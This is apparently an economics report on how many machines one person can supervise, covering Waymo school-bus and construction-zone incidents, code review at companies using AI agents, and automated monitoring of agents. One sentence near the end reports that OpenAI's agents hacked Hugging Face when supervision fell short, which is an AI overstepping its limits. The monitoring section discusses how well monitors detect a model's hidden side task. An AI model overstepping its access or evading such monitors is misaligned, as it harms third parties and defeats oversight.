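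Aurora has centres in Texas and Pennsylvania. If one failed, the company would have to park some of its trucks unless it had doubled its staff so that either centre could cover the whole fleet. May Mobility provides remote help only from its headquarters in Ann Arbor, so if that building loses its connection, the company's vehicles have none until the connection is restored.

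## How attention and accuracy change as the ratio rises

Supervision can also fail when enough people are on duty and no queue has formed. A person watching several machines may not notice that one is in trouble, an agent may answer a request wrongly, or a machine may continue into danger without requesting help. Hiring more people can reduce the first two failures, but it does not prevent the third if agents wait for requests.

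### Watching for rare problems

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed signals they should have seen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it took a double step, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

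Most of the loss came in the first hour, so cutting a shift from 12 hours to eight would probably do little for someone who watches machines continuously. Frequent breaks would do more, but Mackworth's schedule requires two people for each position.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for target objects in images like those from an airport baggage scanner. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Per 1,000 images, a tenfold drop in targets, from 100 to ten, therefore cut the number missed only about fivefold, from 16 to three. If people watch robots in the same way, software that fails less often will also reduce the number of unnoticed failures, but by a smaller proportion.

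People also watch a reliable machine less closely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people caught 33% of its failures. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they caught 82%. The difference appeared only when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as anyone supervising several machines does.

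*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) is the study with conditions closest to those of a remote vehicle centre. Participants spent four hours supervising simulated unmanned vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and were distracted for almost half that time. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it. The second best, who scored only 1% below the top, kept switching between looking away and checking the vehicles. Distraction alone is therefore a poor measure of performance, at least in a single simulator session.

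### The school bus in Austin

An agent who waits for requests does not have to watch for trouble, but can still give a wrong answer, especially if the software suggests one. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students in a flight simulation a computerized aid that was usually right. These students missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

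Experienced users do better, but they still make mistakes. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies, mostly of clinical software, in *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review*, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. An agent who approves a car's proposed plan faces the same risk. In the school-bus case described earlier, however, the person made the mistake and the car relied on it.

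At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, but three others passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. The driver behind it did the same. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

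The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That is unlikely to explain the error, since the car and the bus were both standing still. A rule that agents must work in the United States would not have prevented the error. The agent may have been rushed, had a poor view or misread the question, but the preliminary account does not cover what the agent saw, how long the answer took or how many other requests the agent had handled. The case is therefore evidence that agents make serious mistakes, but not that a high ratio causes them.

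The companies assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do that only if it weighs an agent's answer along with its other evidence. Suppose its cameras indicate a 95% chance that a bus's signals are on, and agents misjudge such a scene once in 100 times. If one agent says the signals are off, there is still a 16% chance that they are on. If a second agent, judging independently, also says they are off, the chance falls to about 0.2%. At $25 an hour, with agents busy half the time, a second one-minute answer costs 83 cents, and the company would need it only when the first answer would send the car past a bus. However, if both agents see the same blurred image, they may make the same mistake.

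Better answers would not have prevented every violation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on Waymo's earlier school-bus recall, describes a car that slowed to 5 mph on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo changed the software, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the company said the change was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked in November 2026. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Reuters did not report how many of the cars had consulted an agent.

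### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognize the zones or prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards too highly. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

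Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The company's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that three cars entered the same closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

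On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It filed a recall on 19 November, before it had finished a remedy, and said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

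Waymo's July recall report does not state whether any of these cars had requested help, and neither do Kelety or The Straits Times. A car that fails to recognize a construction zone has no reason to request help with it, so at least some of the cars probably sent no request. But a car that detected the cones and gave priority to another hazard may have sent one and kept driving while it waited. An agent could also have approved the route, as in Austin. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs, which suggests that it had not requested help, but a passenger cannot see what the car sends to the remote centre.

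The July remedy included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had already entered a construction zone. This helps only if something alerts an agent. When a closure is planned and listed, the company's software can create a request for each car that approaches it, even if the car detects nothing unusual. After a car enters an unlisted closure, the software could do the same for later cars, which might have stopped the second and third cars near Burlingame.

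Continuous monitoring would not depend on such alerts, but if one person earning $25 an hour watched five freeway cars, it would cost $5 per car-hour, or about 8 cents a mile at 60 mph. That is more than all of Waymo's remote assistance would cost at that wage. The watchers would still miss some cars entering closed lanes, because closed lanes are rare and people tend to overlook rare events. For now, Waymo tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel of each car.

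### The cheapest ratio when errors count

The cost formula w/N always favours more machines per person, because it leaves out errors. Suppose that each machine added to a supervisor's load raises the cost of errors by a dollars per machine-hour. Then:

cost per machine-hour = w/N + aN

Wages per machine fall as N rises, and the cost of errors grows. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at:

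cheapest N = √(w/a)

lowest cost = 2√(wa)

With a wage of $25 and a = $0.01, the cheapest ratio is 50 machines per person, which costs $1.00 per machine-hour. If a quadruples to $0.04, the cheapest ratio is 25 and the cost is $2.00.

| Machines per person | Wages | Total if a = $0.01 | Total if a = $0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.50 | $2.60 | $2.90 |
| 25 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| 50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
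| 100 | $0.25 | $1.25 | $4.25 |

A company does not need to find the cheapest ratio exactly, because a ratio twice or half as high costs only 25% more. Lower wages reduce the cheapest ratio, so a company that moves supervision to a country where wages are a quarter as high should halve the number of machines per person if errors are equally common there.

The table also shows that a company chooses too high a ratio if it pays for only some of its errors. If a is $0.04 but other road users bear three-quarters of the cost, the company pays only $0.01 and chooses 50 machines per person. The total cost to everyone is then $2.50 per machine-hour instead of $2.00.

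Some errors do not depend on the ratio. If the freeway cars sent no request, they would have entered the closed lanes no matter how many agents were on duty. Such errors add the same amount to every row of the table, so they do not change which ratio is cheapest. Only better software or alerts from another source can reduce them.

### Whether errors grow in a straight line

The term aN is an assumption. It would be correct if the chance of a wrong answer rose steadily with occupancy. Let k be the increase in that chance between an idle agent and one who is always busy, and C the cost of a wrong answer. Since occupancy is Nλs and each machine makes λ requests an hour:

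a = λ²skC

Suppose a car needs a one-minute answer every 100 minutes, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and being constantly busy raises an agent's chance of giving one by 1 in 600. Then a, the amount each added car raises the hourly cost of errors per car, is one cent. At the cheapest ratio, 50 cars per agent, the agent is busy half the time. If the software improves so that cars need help half as often, a falls to a quarter of its value and the cheapest ratio doubles to 100, but the agent is still busy half the time. On this model, better software should raise the ratio without making agents busier.

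No robotaxi company has published error rates at different ratios, so the evidence on how errors grow comes from other work. In the drone studies, operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which suggests that errors grow slowly at first and then quickly. The engine-gauge experiment suggests the reverse, since people monitored the software well when they had nothing else to do and less well as soon as they had other tasks. The next table compares these two shapes with the straight line. All three cases assume a wage of $25 and errors that cost 50 cents per machine-hour at 50 machines per person.

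| Error cost grows in proportion to | Cheapest ratio | Cost at that ratio | Cost at 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| √N (quickly, then slowly) | 79 | $0.94 | $0.96 |
| N (straight line) | 50 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| N² (slowly, then quickly) | 40 | $0.94 | $2.25 |

If a company misjudges how errors rise with the ratio, it loses at most 6 cents per machine-hour by staying at 50 machines, but it could pay more than twice the lowest cost by going to 100. Raising the ratio in small steps and checking the errors each time is therefore safer.

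Too little work may also cause errors, in which case the cost of errors would fall and then rise as the ratio increases. If boredom costs an extra b dollars for each hour a supervisor is on duty, spread over the machines they supervise, it has the same effect as a higher wage. The cheapest ratio is then √((w + b)/a), or 60 machines if b is $11.

The straight line also leaves out the cost of regulatory action. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes, but it still lost its freeway service in California and gave it up elsewhere. Such a sudden cost is hard to plan for, so a company may have good reason to keep the ratio below the one the formula gives.

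### Alertness and skill

Waymo and its competitors can reasonably reply to the research on vigilance that their agents handle short, varied requests from different cars rather than stare at a dial. Each request prompts them to look at something. The drone participant who did well by checking in regularly supports this view, as do Mackworth's participants who took breaks.

But the correct answers to the requests also have to vary. If an agent approves 210 plans in a shift and 99% of them are sound, about two are wrong, which makes bad plans as rare as the rarest targets in the baggage experiment. If the agent missed 30% of them, as in that experiment, at least one bad plan would be approved in roughly half of all shifts. The agent's actual miss rate could be much lower, because a plan that sends a car into a barrier is easier to spot than an object in a cluttered bag. Still, the risk of missing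 any given bad plan grows as the software improves and bad plans become rarer.

Lisanne Bainbridge raised the opposite worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that automation leaves people with the cases it cannot handle and takes away the everyday practice they need to handle them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, although they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Remote agents mainly need this kind of judgement, so they may lose the skill that is more important to their work.

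Keeping agents busy does not solve this, because each kind of serious incident can still be rare. If one kind happens once a day across a fleet and 300 agents share the work, each sees it about once in ten months. If a team of 30 handles them all, each member sees it about once a month. This is a good reason for a separate incident team like Waymo's, even though splitting the staff loses some of the benefit of pooling. The work can also depend on people outside the company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that after a shooting in Austin, a police officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to disengage a car's software and drive it into a parking garage. An ambulance had to look for another route.

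### Breaks, audits and retraining

Measures that keep agents accurate raise w and lower a. Since the lowest cost is 2√(wa), a measure pays for itself if it cuts a by a larger factor than it raises w. A ten-minute break every hour leaves 50 minutes of cover for 60 minutes of pay, which raises the wage per hour of cover by 20%, so the break must reduce a by more than 17% to pay for itself. That is plausible for people who watch machines continuously, but less certain for agents who already spend half their time waiting for requests, though waiting is not the same as resting.

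Audits are cheaper. If agents are busy half the time and a reviewer checks 5% of their answers, spending as long on each as the agent did, the reviews add about 2.5% to paid time. But the reviewer learns little about any one agent. An agent who gives 210 answers a shift for 220 shifts a year would have about 2,300 of them checked. If one answer in 500 is wrong, the reviewer would find four or five errors, too few to distinguish a careful agent from an average one.

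A company can learn more by mixing in recorded scenes with known answers, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. If one request in 50 is a test, an agent takes more than 900 tests a year, and the company can make them harder than ordinary requests. The tests also let agents see dangerous cases more often. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again.

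Retraining twice a year, as Waymo does, takes about 1% of paid time if each session lasts a day (two days out of 220). Together with the audits and tests, it raises w by about 5%, so the three measures cover their cost if they cut a by 5%.

A company can also measure a directly by giving some agents 30 cars each and others 60, splitting the requests equally between the two groups, and reviewing every answer. On the earlier figures, the first group would be busy 30% of the time and the second 60%, and the second group would give one more wrong answer per 2,000 requests. If the groups' error rates were 0.25% and 0.30%, the company would need about 200,000 answers from each to be confident of the difference. Reviewing 400,000 one-minute answers at $25 an hour costs about $170,000. A fleet with 1,600 cars in service would produce that many requests in 17 days, but one with 100 cars would need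 nine months.

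## Supervising software agents

Review is the main form of supervision for software agents, whereas remote centres use it as an extra check on their staff's answers. Unlike Waymo's agents, who are people, a software agent is a program that runs on a language model and carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, testing it and fixing what fails. A company can copy an agent for the price of the computing time, so it seldom runs short of agents, but it does run short of people to specify each task, approve risky steps and check the results.

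### Why agents per person says little

Suppose a programming task takes someone five hours by hand. With an agent, the same person spends one hour writing the instructions and checking the result. If the agent works alone for four hours, the fan-out formula gives five agents per person. If it works alone for one hour, the formula gives two. Either way the person completes one task an hour, five times the rate by hand, so the slower agent gives a higher ratio but the same output per person.

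The counts that companies publish therefore give little information about supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's own figure that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the AI developer's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic also says that its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Neither figure measures how much of the work anyone checked.

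OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The figure is also self-reported, and it counts all the time agents run, whether or not their work is useful.

A software agent waiting for a person doesn't block traffic or add wage costs. Its finished work can pile up overnight for reviewers to read in the morning, so a company needs little of the spare staff capacity that a robotaxi centre has to pay for.

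Computing time can be expensive, though. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of it a day in mid-August at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If a researcher's day costs $1,600, the first has to produce 38% more to cover the computing, and the second more than five times as much. OpenAI probably pays less than its customers do, which would lower the output needed in both cases.

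### The 1/h limit

Let h be the share of a task's by-hand time that a person still spends on it, including instructions, approvals, checks and corrections. Then:

output per person can rise at most 1/h times

If h is 20%, a five-hour task still takes an hour of a person's time. In a 40-hour week, that person can finish 40 such tasks instead of the eight they could do alone. Lowering h is the only way to raise that number, because adding a thousand agents or making them a thousand times faster would not reduce the time the person spends on each task.

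Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company has already run into this limit, because human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code.

Most jobs include some work that people don't delegate to agents. If people delegate a share p of their work, measured by how long it took by hand, and the delegated work still takes them a fraction h of its original time, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + ph).

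| Share of work delegated | h = 20% | h = 10% | No human time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 5 times | 10 times | no limit |

Someone who delegates half of their work gains little from faster checking. If checking took no time, instead of 20% of the time they would have needed to do the delegated work themselves, their output would rise only from 1.7 times to twice what it was before they delegated.

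Failed attempts lower the gain too. Anthropic says Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only if the user did not have to correct the work. If each attempt takes a person 20% of the time needed to do the task by hand, and the person then does the failed 24% by hand, output rises to 2.3 times the by-hand level, instead of the five times it would reach with no failures. If the person sends each failure back until an attempt succeeds, output rises to 3.8 times. Both figures assume the person notices every failure.

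### More code, fewer releases

The best-documented case is a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

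That increase includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of the AI tools, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the usage levels of April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools and kept growing as they used them more. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, the latter not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods miss part of an effect that builds up over time, but they are more confident that there was a gain than they are about its size.

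The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That equals 12 minutes of a developer's time at a loaded wage of $100 an hour. A developer who works 160 hours a month and opens 44 pull requests spends more than three and a half hours on each, so developers' time still made up nearly all of the cost.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of the AI tools they used, and compared users with similar non-users. Software that completes lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the developers started only about 50% more projects and published 30%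 more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

The researchers attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of their own. The standard production formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights for the two inputs, is:

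output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and only AI effort rises, to 2.8, output rises by 24%. With unlimited AI effort, it would rise by 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but they give a result close to the measured 30%.

Checking is probably not the only bottleneck, because people have limited time to use apps. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

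Anthropic's own figures are much higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic suspects the truth was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, argued that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output per researcher if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, but others at METR disagree.

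The next table converts each result into human time per unit of output, assuming that people worked the same hours as before.

| Source | Unit of output | Increase | Human time per unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, self-reported | Lines of merged code | 8 times | 13% |
| Anthropic, staff poll | Output as staff judged it | about 4 times | 25% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 times | 36% |
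| He and colleagues, raw count | Pull requests | 2.09 times | 48% |
| He and colleagues, preferred estimate | Pull requests | 1.46 times | 68% |
| MIT Sloan on the same study as the commits | Releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

The companies and their developers differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the saving is largest for lines of code, which agents produce directly, and smallest for releases, which people have to decide to publish. These shares cover all of the developers' work, so h is probably lower for the tasks they delegated.

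OpenAI used software to classify its researchers' sessions over six months. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. This figure is self-reported too, and it doesn't measure the time people spent, which determines h. For a six-hour task, h is 20% if the instructions, interventions and final check take 72 minutes in total. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, which may have taken more of people's time.

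### Who reads the code

At the customer-support company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number without one rose fourfold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. So the typical reviewer's capacity for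 careful review hardly changed, and most of the additional code went through without it.

The company may have lost little by this. The share of changes it had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later, and few people at the company would know which code that is.

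Agents also made the remaining reviews slower. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come from reviewers' attention rather than rework.

Review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests at 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged each quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. For people who operate whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been about 50% for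 the same category of contributor in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so the people who adopted fleets were already getting relatively little review of their code.

He and his co-authors also found that an AI-written pull request was no less likely to get a human review than the same author's other work. Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers do not give code less scrutiny because AI wrote it. Review falls behind because some contributors produce far more code than their colleagues can read.

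In open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change, review by a second person is often missing. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI tools received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Projects would want the reverse, because newcomers are less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the program.

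### Approving without reading

An agent's user can also supervise it step by step. Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and the company sees this as a sign that approval can become a habit.

The 97% approval rate does not measure how many requests users read, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But careful reading becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If an agent makes 60 requests a day and a person needs 15 seconds to understand each one, reviewing them takes 15 minutes for one agent and two and a half hours for ten. At a refusal rate of 3%, the person supervising ten agents reads 600 requests to stop 18, and people tend to miss rare problems.

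Anthropic studied Claude Code users' habits in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the longest sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*).

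These habits fit two explanations. Experienced users may have learned when an agent needs watching, so they stop approving routine steps and intervene when something looks wrong. Or they may have grown tired of the approval requests. Some of the change may also come from users adjusting the default settings to suit them, according to the study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted in part. A higher rate of interruptions supports the first explanation, because someone who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But users who no longer approve each step have to notice problems unprompted, and people do this kind of monitoring badly over long periods.

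Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on most of its plans. It says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it merge about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic sells the product and ran the tests itself. The 25% difference is also weak evidence that the mode increases output, because the keenest users of AI tools often produce more to begin with. At the customer-support company, for example, early adopters were already far ahead of their colleagues before they had the tools.

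### Checking as the limit on growth

If agents keep getting cheaper and people do not, checking will become most of the cost of a task. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe the cost of automating work as falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying it falls more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Suppose a result takes $20 of someone's time to check. As the agent's cost falls from $50 to $5 to 50 cents, the total falls from $70 to $25 to $20.50. The human share rises from 29% to 80% to 98%, and another hundredfold drop in the price of computing would save less than 50 cents.

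The three economists expect a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. In their theory, profits then move to whoever can supply reliable test data, prove where a result came from or insure customers against its failure.

They argue that people can verify only so much work, but a company can release work that nobody has verified. Suppose a task that used to take a person five hours now takes 15 minutes of instructing an agent and 45 minutes of checking its work. One result in ten is faulty, checking catches 80% of the faults, and fixing those takes the person no extra time.

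| Results that someone checks | Tasks per 40-hour week | Compared with working by hand | Faults that get through per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 5 times | 0.8 |
| One in three | 80 | 10 times | 5.9 |
| None | 160 | 20 times | 16 |

Dropping the checks quadruples output but lets through 20 times as many faults. It pays if a fault costs less than about eight times the value of a finished task and there are enough worthwhile tasks to fill the week. Real tasks differ, so a sensible company checks changes to its payment system but not changes to an internal report. One paper recommends deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

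Some work also takes much less time to check than to do. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer overseeing it estimated the work would have taken a person four years. If the engineer spent all of April on it, h was about 2%. An engineer can confirm a result like this from the error count without reading every fix, but no similar measure can show whether a program's design will suit next year's customers.

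### AI that checks AI

The main reply to Catalini and his co-authors is that software can do much of the checking. If AI reviewers and automatic tests cut the 45 minutes of human checking in the example to 15, h falls from 20% to 10% and the limit on the gain rises from five times to ten. If they removed human checking entirely, the 15 minutes of instructions would still cap the gain at 20 times.

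Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The result is self-reported but impressive, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. The other two-thirds would still have reached users, and the figure doesn't include how many false alarms engineers would have had to read.

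The test also provides little evidence of how well AI checks AI. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so it tested Claude mainly on code that people wrote. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. If the agent misreads a request, the reviewer may misread it in the same way, and any tests the agent writes may contain the same mistake. The next table assumes that each AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults outside its blind spots.

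| AI reviewers | Faults missed if reviewers err independently | Faults missed if none can see a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 4% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 26% |

Extra AI reviewers soon stop helping when they share blind spots with the agents they check. If one AI reviewer misses 40% of faults and a person independently catches 80% of those, 8% get through, less than a third of what three AI reviewers would miss. This estimate assumes that a quarter of faults fall in the shared blind spots, and the value of human review depends heavily on that share. If agents and AI reviewers share almost no blind spots, a company can justify replacing most of its human reviewers.

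Developers also use AI to judge how well AI works. Claude rated the sessions behind Anthropic's 76% success rate, and an agent classified OpenAI's sessions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

AI reviewers can also watch for dangerous actions, a separate job from checking the quality of the work. Anthropic says software screens every action by its 30,000 internal agents before the action is carried out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. A slower system flags about 100,000 session records a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Business Today reported that the flagged records are one or two in every thousand, which would mean people see about one record in every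 one to two million.

Fifty cases at two hours each would take fewer than three full-time employees. That is a small labour cost for supervising 30,000 agents, but effective supervision depends on the software choosing the right 50 cases. In an experiment by METR (2026), a model's accuracy in detecting another model's hidden side task depended on the relative capability of the two, so a company may have to upgrade its monitors whenever it upgrades its agents.

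The monitoring also uses computing power. In one July week, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, which includes safety research as well as monitoring. The share was about 12% for the part of that research and development that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative.

Supervision of OpenAI's agents proved insufficient in 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, a cost that ratios of agents to people do not include.

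## Prices, jobs and competition when supervision gets cheaper

Besides changing a company's wage bill, cheaper supervision affects which work is worth giving to machines, how much companies spend on better software, how many companies can compete and what jobs remain. The effect on which work is worth automating is clearest with sidewalk delivery robots, because a trip earns only a few dollars and a supervisor's wage can easily use that up.

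### Deliveries worth a few dollars

The cost formula w/N gives the cost of supervising one delivery:

supervision per delivery = w × hours per delivery / N

Suppose a delivery takes half an hour, including the return trip, and the loaded wage is $30 an hour. *Analytical model for large-scale design of sidewalk delivery robot systems* (2023) assumes a $5,000 robot that lasts two years, or $6.85 a day, and maintenance of 6 cents a mile. At ten deliveries a day and 1.5 miles each, these costs add 78 cents to each delivery. Starship, the largest operator of such robots, built its business on delivery fees of $1 to $3, according to Sacra's *Ground Robots Cut Food Delivery Premium*. The table uses a fee of $3.

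| Robots per person | Supervision per delivery | Total cost per delivery | Profit or loss at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.00 | $15.78 | −$12.78 |
| 3 | $5.00 | $5.78 | −$2.78 |
| 7 | $2.14 | $2.92 | +$0.08 |
| 10 | $1.50 | $2.28 | +$0.72 |
| 20 | $0.75 | $1.53 | +$1.47 |

Delivery-robot companies have worked at several of these ratios. In interviews for *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), one person in the industry put the customary ratio at about three robots per person and Starship's at about seven. Another said his company had used one person per robot until recently. These are insiders' estimates, but they suggest that the usual ratio in 2025 was too low for a $3 delivery to be profitable.

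*CostNav* divides a robot's up-front cost by the profit on each delivery to find how many deliveries it takes to recover that cost. At three robots per person, the $5,000 robot never pays for itself. At seven, it takes about 6,500 deliveries, or 21 months of the robot's two-year life, and at ten, about 3,500, or just under a year.

Each rise in the ratio makes lower-priced deliveries worthwhile. A delivery has to earn at least $5.78 at three robots per person, but only $2.28 at ten. Daniel Singer, chief business officer of the robot company Coco, gives the example of a shop owner who needs to move goods between branches but doesn't think it worth sending an employee (Asplund, in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*). At $30 an hour, a 20-minute errand costs $10 in wages, over four times the cost of the robot's trip at ten per person. Serve Robotics (2026), which runs sidewalk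 robots in US cities, has already added laundry to its deliveries of food and groceries.

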